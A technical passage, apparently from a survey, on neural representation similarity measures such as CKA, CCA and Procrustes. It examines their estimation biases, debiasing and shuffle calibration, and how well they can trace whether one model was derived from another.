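The measures give conflicting results for the same pair of networks, so researchers need a way to choose among them. Nobody knows the true similarity of two representations, so the measures can't be calibrated against it. Researchers instead collect pairs that they have some other reason to call similar or different, and check whether the scores fall in the expected order. Whether a measure passes depends on those reasons. Most of the established checks assume that two networks trained in the same way from different seeds should count as similar, but such networks are unrelated, and a test of lineage has to tell them apart from relatives.

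### Matching layers across seeds

Kornblith and colleagues introduced the best-known check along with CKA. They trained ten networks of identical design from different random seeds to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. These were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. For each layer of one network, they used the measure to find the most similar layer of another, and counted a success if the two layers were at the same depth. Excluding the output layer, each network had nine layers, so random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

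They repeated the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers. Here the results depended on which of four points in a sublayer they took the activations from.

| Measure | Layers matched, convolutional networks | Layers matched, Transformers (lowest and highest of four points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
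| SVCCA, better version | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| Guessing | about 11% | about 8% |

On the convolutional networks, the CCA family did little better than guessing, while linear CKA matched almost every layer correctly. Normalization was essential, since HSIC, which is CKA without the final division, matched only 22.2% of the layers. This is presumably because a layer with large activations has a high HSIC with almost any other layer.

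On the Transformers, every measure passed, and linear CKA did worse than plain CCA at three of the four points. One likely reason is that CCA works poorly on wide layers, and the Transformer layers were much narrower than convolutional layers, which have a neuron for each filter at every position in the image. The well-known 99.3% figure comes from convolutional networks, which matter less for most disputes about lineage because language models are Transformers.

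### Changes that alter what a network can do

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good measure should respond to important changes (sensitivity) and ignore unimportant ones (specificity). They began by treating a change of seed as unimportant, so their "specificity" is nearly the reverse of the specificity that a test of lineage needs.

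Ding and colleagues first compared five pairs of models of BERT, an early Transformer language model from Google. The two models in each pair differed only in their pretraining seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network, which they counted as a failure. CKA did better by their standard. Under CKA, layer 7 of the first model was closer to layer 7 of the second than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance performed better than PWCCA but worse than CKA.

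In one test, researchers deleted principal components from the last layer of a BERT model, starting with the smallest. To see how much information was left, they trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative sentences using the remaining activations. They counted the damage as detected once a measure placed the truncated representation further from the original than the representation of a network trained from a different random seed. PWCCA detected the damage after about 55% of the components had been deleted, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%. Procrustes detected it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and CKA at 97%, with accuracy at 63%. Guessing would give 50%.

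This was a poor result for CKA as a detector of lost information, but it is mildly encouraging for tracing lineage. A truncated representation is a damaged copy of the original. Until almost all of its components had been deleted, CKA rated it as more similar to the original than an unrelated network's representation. However, this was an easy test, because the smallest components were deleted first and CKA gives those very little weight.

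To avoid relying on intuitions about what matters, Ding and colleagues also built a set of benchmarks. In each, they took the representation with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference, then checked whether representations further from the reference also differed more in accuracy. The table gives some of the rank correlations for language models, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| What varies between the representations | Task | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
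|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed, layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed, components deleted | Probe: is a sentence positive? | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

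Procrustes was the most consistent of the three measures, though none was much use in the last two rows. The third row covers 100 models fine-tuned from a single pretrained BERT, identical except for the fine-tuning seed. They did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on the harder sentences ranged from zero to nearly 60%. All three measures picked up part of this variation, although CKA's correlation dropped to 0.19 at the last layer, where PWCCA's was 0.57. Sensitivity to seeds had looked like a fault, but these results led Ding and colleagues to conclude that some of it reflected real differences in behaviour.

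These 100 models are also siblings. PWCCA tells them apart well, which suggests that it might give some close relatives rather low similarity scores and so be a less robust test of lineage.

### Six tests and no overall winner

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (collections of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

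Two of the tests rely on predictions. For models that differ only in seed, they ask whether pairs with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy, or make more similar predictions on individual inputs. The other four rely on the design of the experiment:

- **Label randomization:** some models learn from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones.
- **Shortcuts:** the training data contain planted cues that give away the right answer to varying degrees.
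- **Augmentation:** the models see different amounts of artificially altered training data.
- **Layer order:** within one network, layers close together should be more similar than layers far apart.

In the first three of these, each group contains five models trained under the same conditions with different seeds. A measure does well if it scores pairs within a group higher than pairs from different groups.

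No measure ranked best in all three domains. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which is related to neighbour overlap, was best for vision. Second-order cosine similarity, which also depends only on each input's neighbourhood, was best for graphs. Procrustes ranked in the top half in all three domains.

CKA ranked first in language by doing fairly well on most tests. For BERT on movie reviews, it did not come first in any of the six tests. On the test of separating models by how far their labels had been randomized, CKA scored 0.59 out of 1, against 0.99 for aligned cosine similarity, which rotates one representation onto the other and then compares them input by input. On the same test with an image network, CKA scored 1.00.

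A high rank in this test doesn't show that a measure can detect lineage either. To save computation, Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned all their ALBERT language models from the same pretrained network. They did the same with SmolLM2, and also started their vision Transformers from pretrained weights. The ALBERT models therefore share a lineage, whichever group they belong to. A perfect detector of lineage would give every pair of them the same high score and fail to separate the groups.

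### Recovering the architecture

Neuroscientists often compare artificial networks with brain recordings and take the best match as a clue to how the brain works. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this reasoning in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with a target network whose architecture they knew. They used six architectures, including convolutional networks, a Transformer and a recurrent network (one whose connections form loops). The correct candidate had the same architecture as the target but a different seed, except in the case of MLP-Mixer, where it was an exact copy.

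Linear regression gave the highest score to the wrong architecture at several layers. For example, it rated the recurrent network as the best match for ResNet18, a plain convolutional network, so a neuroscientist would have inferred loops that were not there. CKA gave the highest score to the correct architecture for every target tested, but some of the wrong ones scored nearly as high.

The MLP-Mixer result is the most relevant to lineage, because an exact copy is the closest possible relative. The other candidates still scored nearly as high as the copy when Han and colleagues used only 3,000 of the target's neurons in each layer, to imitate the limits of brain recordings. With all the neurons, the copy's score is 1 by definition, and the correct candidates outscored the others by much larger margins. Natural photographs and realistic objects also separated the architectures better than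 textures and noise did.

Han and colleagues also asked whether the scores can identify a target's broad type of architecture when its exact architecture is not among the candidates. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision Transformers with three targets. The scores for the two types overlapped heavily. For two of the targets, one a convolutional network and the other a Transformer, CKA scores did not differ significantly between the types at seven layers for each target.

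Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable verdict with a similar criterion in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*. They took 35 image models trained on the same dataset and sorted them into six families by architecture and training method. They measured the gap between within-family and between-family scores, in units of the scores' typical spread. The gap was 3.95 for representational similarity analysis, 3.91 for linear CKA, 2.96 for Procrustes and 1.02 for SVCCA. In general, measures that allowed more flexible transformations of one representation into the other separated the families less well.

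Wu and colleagues call the properties behind this separation "fingerprints" of model families, but they group models by architecture and training method rather than descent. AlexNet and ResNet-152 belong to the same family because both are convolutional networks trained with labels, although neither supplied weights to the other. *Measuring the Measures* (2025), an earlier paper on the same 35 models, acknowledges that the grouping rests on human intuition and that models from different families may sometimes converge. Using a measure that groups models by architecture to trace lineage will lead to false accusations between developers who happen to use the same architecture.

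### Indifference to the seed

Apart from the tests based on accuracy and predictions, nearly all these checks assume that two networks that differ only in random seed should score high. Kornblith and colleagues even considered it an advantage of CKA that it showed more similarity between such networks than earlier measures had.

That makes sense for someone who wants to know what a kind of network learns in general, but not everyone accepts that choice. *Transferred Discrepancy* (2020) describes pairs of image classifiers that were trained on simplified versions of the CIFAR-10 task and differed only in their random seed. When the researchers used the networks' features for the full task, the two networks in a pair disagreed on 21% of the test images in one case and 37% in another. They concluded that the networks had not learned the same features.

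For lineage, the trouble is easy to state with three scores. Let *w* be the score of two layers at different depths in unrelated networks, *u* the score of corresponding layers in unrelated networks, and *r* the score of corresponding layers in a parent and its child. Matching layers requires

$$u > w,$$

whereas detecting lineage requires

$$r > u.$$

The layer-matching test doesn't compare a parent with its child, so it doesn't measure *r*. Suppose one measure gives *w* = 0.50, *u* = 0.60 and *r* = 0.95, while another gives the same *w* and *r* but *u* = 0.94. Both match every layer correctly, but the gap between related and unrelated networks is 0.35 for the first and only 0.01 for the second.

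A measure can pass the test by ignoring whatever the seed changes, but this raises *u*. Since no score can exceed 1, relatives then have less room to stand out. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between networks with different seeds approaches 1 as the layers get wider. They had reason to welcome this result, but it would make a copy harder to pick out among very wide networks.

PWCCA's failure in the BERT experiment also shows the kind of sensitivity that a test of lineage needs. PWCCA rated layer 7 as more similar to every other layer of its own network than to layer 7 of an independently trained one, so one could tell from its scores which network a layer came from. Ding and colleagues counted this as a defect. The experiment doesn't test lineage itself, because the layers of one network pass activations directly to each other, while a parent and child network do not.

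### Can a measure match layers and still pick out relatives?

Nothing in this argument rules out a measure that does both, since *w* < *u* < *r* is perfectly consistent. There is also some evidence that CKA can achieve it. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) studied fine-tuning in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs, fine-tuned copies of it on chest X-rays, and trained other networks on the X-rays from random weights. These are the CKA scores at five successive depths:

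| Pair | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two children of one parent | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Child and unrelated network | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Two unrelated networks | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.04 |

Up to block 3, related models have much higher CKA similarity than unrelated ones. So CKA, which has the best record at matching layers across seeds, can also distinguish related models from unrelated ones. The strong form of the objection, that CKA cannot detect lineage because it ignores differences between seeds, is wrong.

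The result for the last block is less reassuring, because the child scores lower with its own parent (0.05) than with an unrelated network trained on the same X-rays (0.08). Fine-tuning changes the late layers most, and those are also the layers where networks trained for the same task should be most alike. Yet ReSi tested its measures mainly on the final hidden layer, and Wu and colleagues also used the layer just before the output.

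Other studies of fine-tuning found similar results. In *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks for artistic images* (2020), linear CKA was highest between networks fine-tuned on the same paintings from the same starting weights. The similarity between the pretrained network and its fine-tuned version again fell with depth. *Evaluating deep transfer learning for whole-brain cognitive decoding* (2021) reports that models pretrained on brain scans generally stayed very similar to their fine-tuned descendants.

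A measure can also be bad at matching layers and still carry information about the starting weights. Measures based on CCA did no better than chance at matching layers in Kornblith and colleagues' convolutional networks. *Transfusion* (2019) used a version of CCA to compare medical image models before and after training, and found that the lowest layers stayed closest to their starting point. In the first layer of a ResNet-50, the similarity of two networks before training also strongly predicted their similarity afterwards, even when both had started from random weights.

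One reason not to rely too heavily on the X-ray experiment is that its scores for unrelated networks are oddly low. Neyshabur and colleagues got almost zero, while Tang and colleagues found an average of 0.69 for unrelated language models, and Kornblith and colleagues found substantial similarity between image networks with different seeds. The reason for the difference isn't clear, though the images or the way of estimating CKA may be responsible. With a baseline that low, nearly any inherited similarity would stand out.

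Second, the related networks in this experiment share pretraining data as well as weights. Both children come from a network that learned from millions of photographs, while the unrelated networks never saw any, so the children's similarity could come partly from the shared data. To separate the two effects, researchers could pretrain several networks on the same data from different seeds, fine-tune each of them several times, and compare children of the same parent with children of different parents.

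A collection of models with known parentage has existed since at least 2021. The last two rows of Ding and colleagues' benchmark table come from 100 BERT models, made by fine-tuning each of ten separately pretrained networks ten times. The models share an architecture, pretraining data and a task, and they form 450 pairs with a common parent and 4,500 without one. Ding and colleagues used the models to predict accuracy on antonyms and numbers, not to sort them into families.

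## Why can two unrelated sets of activations score close to 1?

When a layer has many neurons and the probe set is small, CKA is high even for two tables of random numbers, so part of the score that unrelated models get does not come from what they have learned.

Suppose we fill two matrices, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each matrix imitates the activations of a layer of 8,192 neurons, a width found in large language models, on 200 inputs. The matrices are unrelated, but their linear CKA is about 0.976. Treating that score as evidence of copying would repeat the mistake made in the Solar dispute.

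### Each input compared with itself

CKA compares the Gram matrices *K* and *L*, whose entries are inner products between a network's responses to two inputs. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of a response with itself. With *d* neurons, this is a sum of *d* squares that average 1, so it is about *d*, or 8,192. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of *d* products of unrelated numbers. It averages 0 and has variance *d*, so its typical size is √*d*, or about 91. Both matrices therefore have large, nearly equal numbers on the diagonal and small positive or negative numbers everywhere else.

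The numerator of CKA adds up the products of matching entries. The *n* diagonal products are each about *d*², which makes *nd*². Off the diagonal, matching entries have opposite signs as often as the same sign, so their products cancel on average. The denominator is the sum of squares of one table, since both tables have the same expected sum. The diagonal contributes *nd*² again, and the roughly *n*² other entries contribute about *d* each. So

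$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{d+n},$$

and 8,192/8,392 is 0.976. (Strictly, this is a ratio of averages and not the average of the ratio, but for matrices this large the difference is tiny. Centering changes both sums slightly and leaves their ratio the same.) For layers of different widths, *d*₁ and *d*₂, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the more general form

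$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/d_1)(1+n/d_2)}}.$$

It takes a great many inputs to bring the score of random numbers near zero:

| Inputs | 1,024 neurons | 4,096 neurons | 8,192 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.837 | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| 1,000 | 0.506 | 0.804 | 0.891 |
| 10,000 | 0.093 | 0.291 | 0.450 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.076 |

The high score comes from the diagonal of each similarity table. With 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, the diagonal holds 0.5% of the entries in each table but 97.6% of the sum of squares. Diagonal entries show only that each input is similar to itself, which is true in any network.

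Other similarity measures inflate to different degrees. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that, in simulations with independent random data, Procrustes similarity also rises with width, while the rank-based version of representational similarity analysis stays near zero. This fits the explanation above, because the rank-based version leaves out the diagonal. The chance score of neighbour overlap does not depend on width.

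Inflation also affects networks that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of inputs, the CKA of two partly similar Gaussian representations approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the true similarity. If *c* is the score they would get with unlimited inputs, the same counting as before gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d+nc}{d+n}.$$

With 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, true scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 become 0.976, 0.988 and 1. The order is preserved only among pairs of equal width. A pair with 1,024 neurons and a true score of 0.8 gets about 0.967, which is lower than the 0.976 for an unrelated pair with 8,192 neurons.

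### Fewer directions than neurons

The figure of 0.976 is close to a worst case. It assumes that all 8,192 neurons vary independently, and real neurons don't. Many of them rise and fall together, so a few directions account for most of the variance. Chun and colleagues measure the effective number of directions by the participation ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

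where the λ's are the variances along the principal components. If *d* directions have equal variance, γ is *d*. If one direction dominates, γ is close to 1. In the earlier example with four inputs, the eigenvalues were 16 and 4, which gives 400/272, or about 1.5.

We can now repeat the derivation with unequal variances. A diagonal entry averages the sum of the λ's, and an off-diagonal entry has a variance equal to the sum of their squares. If both networks have the same participation ratio, the expected score for independent data becomes roughly

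$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+n}.$$

With 200 inputs and a participation ratio of 50, the baseline is 0.2, however many neurons the layer has. This is much less alarming than 0.976, but nobody can calculate the baseline from a model's published specifications, because it depends on the layer, the probe set and the training. A model whose activations are spread across more dimensions will have a higher baseline.

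Width still affects chance scores in trained networks. Gröger and colleagues compared image models from two families, using 1,024 images and holding the architecture, data and training method fixed within each family. Pairs with greater combined width tended to score higher by chance, with a correlation of 0.88.

Uncorrected CKA can fail to distinguish matched data from shuffled data. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared two image networks with the brain activity of people who had looked at the same pictures. They then shuffled the brain data, so that a network's response to one picture was paired with the brain's response to another. For functional MRI, with 720 pictures, uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one. For magnetoencephalography,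 which measures the brain's magnetic fields, the two scores were equal.

Murphy and colleagues also replaced the brain recordings with purely random data, which scored differently from the shuffled recordings. They suggest that CKA is partly sensitive to a general pattern in how brains respond to pictures. A simpler explanation is that shuffling the rows of a recording leaves its participation ratio unchanged, whereas independent random numbers have a much higher participation ratio and so a higher chance score.

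### Leaving out the diagonal

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, the natural remedy is to leave it out. Chun and colleagues credit the usual formula to work by Song and others in 2012. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and **1** a column of ones. The debiased estimate of HSIC, the unnormalized quantity inside CKA, is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

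The first term adds up the products of matching off-diagonal entries. Ordinary centering would bring back comparisons of an input with itself, so the other two terms do the centering instead. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in both the numerator and the denominator. Its value can be slightly negative, because errors around a true value of zero can average out only if some estimates fall below zero.

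In the four-input example, the bracket comes to 28 + 66.7 − 100 = −5.3 for the two networks together and 172 + 66.7 − 100 = 138.7 for each network with itself. Debiased CKA is therefore −5.3/138.7 ≈ −0.04, compared with 0.47 for ordinary CKA. The 0.47 correctly measured how similarly the two networks represented those four inputs, but four inputs are far too few to support conclusions about inputs in general.

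Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on random matrices with 1,024 rows. One had 1,024 columns, and they widened the other from 10 columns to 250,000. By the formula above, ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. Debiased CKA showed no similarity at any width. On the brain data, it was zero for random and shuffled recordings and slightly positive for correctly ordered functional MRI. It also reproduced a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas resemble the early layers of image networks and later areas resemble later layers. For magnetoencephalography, it showed no similarity even when the recordings were in the correct order.

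### When the neurons are a sample too

Murphy and colleagues took these results to mean that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of neurons. Chun and colleagues object that this holds only when the true similarity is zero. Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region, and they want to know how similar the whole regions are. Recording too few neurons biases the score downward, and the usual debiased estimator doesn't correct for it. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and every neuron has the same variance, the expected score is about

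$$\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_1-1}{m_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_2-1}{m_2}\right)}}.$$

For two identical regions with a participation ratio of 100, recording 100 neurons from each gives a score of about 0.5 instead of 1.

The cause is again a comparison of something with itself. CKA's denominator compares a network with itself, so each recorded neuron is paired with itself, which makes the denominator too large. The numerator compares different neurons, so it doesn't have this problem. Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves out the pairs that match a neuron or an input with itself. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys by splitting the electrodes in one brain region into two groups, for which the true score should be 1 on average. The older estimators gave scores well below 1 that depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close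 to 1 even with few electrodes.

The direction of the bias can depend on whether the neurons count as a sample. Xiong and colleagues point out that if they do, the true CKA of two independent Gaussian clouds is 1. With infinitely many neurons, every input would be perpendicular to every other in both networks, so the two Gram matrices would be the same up to scale. In that case, 0.976 is slightly too low. If the neurons are fixed and only the inputs are a sample, the true CKA is 0, and 0.976 is far too high.

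A researcher tracing a language model's lineage can usually record every neuron in a layer. Only the inputs are then sampled, so the standard debiased estimator is the right one. The correction for sampling neurons matters if the researcher keeps only some of them, either to save computation or to imitate a brain recording, as Han and colleagues did.

### Why some bias always remains

Debiased CKA still has some bias. Its numerator and denominator can each be right on average, but dividing one by the other and taking square roots introduces a new error. When the neurons are a sample, no estimator can remove the bias entirely.

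The proof that Xiong and colleagues published in November 2026 uses a simple family of networks. In the first network, every neuron has the same pattern of responses. In the second, each neuron has that pattern with probability *p*, and otherwise has another pattern that is equally strong and uncorrelated with the first. The true CKA works out as

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}.$$

Now suppose a researcher records *m* neurons of the second network. The only information they contain about *p* is ν, the number that have the first pattern. If an estimator gives $t_\nu$ on average when that number is ν, its overall average is

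$$\sum_{\nu=0}^{m}\binom{m}{\nu}p^{\nu}(1-p)^{m-\nu}\,t_\nu.$$

This is a polynomial in *p* for any estimator, but the true CKA is not, so the two can't be equal over any range of *p*. The same argument applies to the squared Procrustes distance, which equals 2 − 2√*p* in this family.

The Centered Kernel Distance avoids the problem because its square involves no division:

$$D^2 = \text{HSIC}(K,K)+\text{HSIC}(L,L)-2\,\text{HSIC}(K,L).$$

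Here one first divides each Gram matrix by its number of neurons. Each of the three terms has an unbiased estimator, and adding unbiased estimates gives another unbiased estimate. Xiong and colleagues also bounded its variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat D^2) \le C\,(D^2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac1n+\frac1{m_1}+\frac1{m_2}.$$

The constant *C* depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. The error shrinks at the same rate however complex the inputs are, so natural images need not require far more samples than simple patterns. When two networks differ substantially, the first term dominates, and the typical error in *D*² is proportional to √ε. The first term vanishes when the networks are identical, so the error shrinks faster, in proportion to ε.

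The bound also implies that a test with few inputs gains more from extra inputs than from extra neurons. With 200 inputs and 4,096 neurons per network, ε is 0.0055. Doubling the neurons would lower it only to 0.0052, while doubling the inputs would lower it to 0.0030. Xiong and colleagues recommend roughly equal numbers of inputs and neurons, and a lineage test with a few hundred prompts has far fewer inputs than that.

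The drawback is that the distance depends on scale. If a copy's activations were all twice as large as its parent's, the two would have a CKA of 1 but could be far apart by this measure. That would make the distance less robust as a signature. Xiong and colleagues list the lack of normalization as a limitation and don't claim that their distance is generally better than CKA.

### Reporting the best pair of layers

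The way researchers summarize their results can also inflate the score. They often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare all the pairs and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers between them, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above the average.

If the scores varied independently and followed a normal distribution, the highest of 4 would be about one standard deviation above the mean on average, and the highest of 1,024 more than three. Scores from neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the effective number of comparisons. But Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum of *M* chance scores is at most

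$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

whether or not the scores are independent. Here μ is the mean chance score, σ measures how much the scores vary and *C* is a constant.

They also simulated pairs of unrelated models with between 2 and 128 layers, using random numbers for the activations. The best CKA score was systematically higher for the deeper models. The excess is proportional to σ, so it should be largest with small probe sets, where chance scores vary most. Large models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the two kinds of inflation add up. The same problem arises when searching a library for a model's most likely parent, because the best score is picked from many candidate models, just as it is picked here from many layer pairs.

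### Shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues propose one procedure for both kinds of inflation. It keeps one network's representation fixed and shuffles the rows of the other's, much as Murphy and colleagues did with the brain data. Shuffling destroys any correspondence between the two networks' responses but preserves each network's own properties, including its number of neurons and participation ratio. The large diagonal entries also stay on the diagonal, so the shuffled scores contain the same inflation as the original score.

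The four inputs in the example can be put in 24 possible orders. Across these, scores of 0.06, 0.47, 0.94 and 1 each occur four times, and 0.24 occurs eight times. The average is 0.49, so the original score of 0.47 is slightly below the average for a random order.

With more inputs there are too many orders to try, so one takes a random selection of *B* shuffles. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200. If *s* is the original score and $s^{(b)}$ the score after shuffle *b*, the p-value is

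$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b: s^{(b)}\ge s\}}{B+1}.$$

It estimates how often a score at least as high as *s* would occur if the networks' responses were unrelated. The threshold τ at the 5% level is the score 95% of the way up the sorted list of original and shuffled scores. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of 201 scores, so the original score must be among the top ten to exceed τ. If the responses are unrelated, this happens at most 5% of the time.

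The last step puts the threshold at 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the threshold is 0.98, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.5 and a raw score of 0.97 becomes 0.

The highest score among many layer pairs should be compared with the highest scores that arise by chance. To obtain these, one applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs, records the highest, and repeats the process. Correcting each layer pair separately and then choosing the best is not enough, because in the simulations the resulting scores still rose with depth.

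Shuffling works for any similarity measure, including those with no known debiased formula. For CKA, Gröger and colleagues found that the shuffling correction closely matches the debiased estimator. In the four-input example, the two agree exactly if the average shuffled score replaces the threshold: (0.47 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) is −0.04, the same as debiased CKA.

The guarantee holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. They aren't if each row is a token and many tokens come from the same sentence, as in one of Kornblith and colleagues' experiments. Shuffling single tokens would break up the sentences and could make the chance scores vary too little, so that unrelated networks pass too often. The shuffles would have to keep each sentence's tokens together, for example by exchanging whole sentences of equal length.

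Even a correct shuffle tests only whether the two sets of responses are related at all. Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of one language model and one vision model, giving the language model a text and the vision model the matching image. Calibration removed most of the apparent rise in CKA with model size, but every pair still passed at the 5% level. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. None of these vision models got its weights from the language model it was paired with, so a lineage test that used this criterion would wrongly identify all 204 pairs as related by descent.

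The activations of two models that process the same inputs competently will nearly always be related in some way, and a p-value of 0.002 can't show why. A test for lineage therefore needs a baseline from unrelated models on the same probe set, such as Tang and colleagues' 0.69, which was already debiased.

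## Can CKA change while the network's behaviour stays the same?

CKA can change greatly while the network's behaviour stays the same. Two networks can also have a high CKA and behave quite differently. Neither problem comes from the estimation bias that inflates scores on small probe sets, so a better estimator won't fix them. CKA compares representations, but a network's output also depends on what the later layers do with those representations.

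In a lineage test, a child network could therefore have low CKA with its parent even if both compute the same function, and unrelated networks could have high CKA for reasons that have little to do with what they compute.

### Ten inputs out of a thousand

Suppose two unrelated networks have 10 neurons each, and their activations on 1,000 inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. By the formula *d*/(*d* + *n*), their CKA is about 0.01. Adding 32 to the activation of one neuron in each network, on the same ten inputs, raises the score to about 0.77. The neuron can be different in each network, since CKA is invariant to rotation.

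To see why, let *q* be the share of inputs that move and *c* the distance. The move adds variance

$$a = c^2 q(1-q) = 32^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 10.1$$

along one direction in each network, where every direction previously had variance 1. The new variance follows the same pattern over the inputs in both networks (high for the ten, low for the rest), so the two affected neurons have a covariance of *a*. All the other covariances between the networks stay near zero. Therefore

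$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{a^2}{(1+a)^2+9} \approx \frac{103}{133} \approx 0.77.$$

Moving the ten inputs by 100 instead of 32 gives 0.98, although the networks still have nothing in common on the other 990.

Debiased CKA is about 0.75, so the correction hardly helps. The ten moved inputs account for 100 entries in each Gram matrix, and the correction leaves out only ten of these, the ones on the diagonal. The other 90 compare different moved inputs and are just as large, because all ten moved in the same direction. If each had moved in its own direction, ordinary CKA would be about 0.26 and debiased CKA about zero. Shuffling the inputs would not reveal the problem either, because the same ten inputs are unusual in both networks.

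Other measures change less. Procrustes similarity, which multiplies standard deviations instead of variances, rises from under 0.1 to a little over 0.5. The overlap of nine nearest neighbours rises only from 0.009 to about 0.019, because each input counts equally, however far away it is.

### Large activations and block structure

Language models produce outliers much like these. A few of their neurons take values that can be thousands of times larger than usual, mostly at the first token of a text or at punctuation. Whether this distorts CKA depends on how the researcher builds the matrix. If every row comes from the last token of a prompt and the large value is the same in all of them, centering removes it. If every token has its own row, only some rows contain the large value, and the first tokens have the same effect as the ten inputs above.

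Two unrelated language models could get a high CKA score because both respond strongly to first tokens. The large activations might be in the same neurons in a parent and its child but in different neurons in unrelated models. CKA ignores that difference, which would be useful for tracing lineage.

Researchers have seen a related effect inside single networks that are very wide or deep. Their CKA maps, which are tables of the scores between every two layers, show a large block of late layers that all score close to 1 with each other, known as block structure. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) examined such networks with debiased CKA, so the bias from the diagonal can't explain the block.

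*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith later found that a few dominant data points with similar characteristics cause the block. This fits with what Islam and colleagues saw in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Ordinary CKA showed the block, but it became much fainter in the late layers or disappeared when they counted only near neighbours as similar.

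### Lowering CKA without changing the classes

Outliers can also make two nearly identical representations look unrelated. Davari and colleagues worked out what happens when one takes a representation, copies it, and moves some of the inputs in the copy a distance *c* in one direction. Let *S* be the set of inputs that stay where they are, ρ their share of the total, $\bar x_S$ their mean position and γ the participation ratio, the effective number of directions in the original. For centered data, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

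$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar x_S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

as *c* grows. At large distances, the copy contains essentially one pattern, which records whether an input moved. The formula gives the extent to which the original's variance already followed that pattern.

Moving a single input far enough can bring CKA close to zero, even though the other inputs have not changed relative to each other. Because CKA centers the data, moving one input is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way, so *S* can be that one input. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 50 and an input of average length, CKA between the original and altered representations approaches √50/9,999, or about 0.0007, as the input moves farther away.

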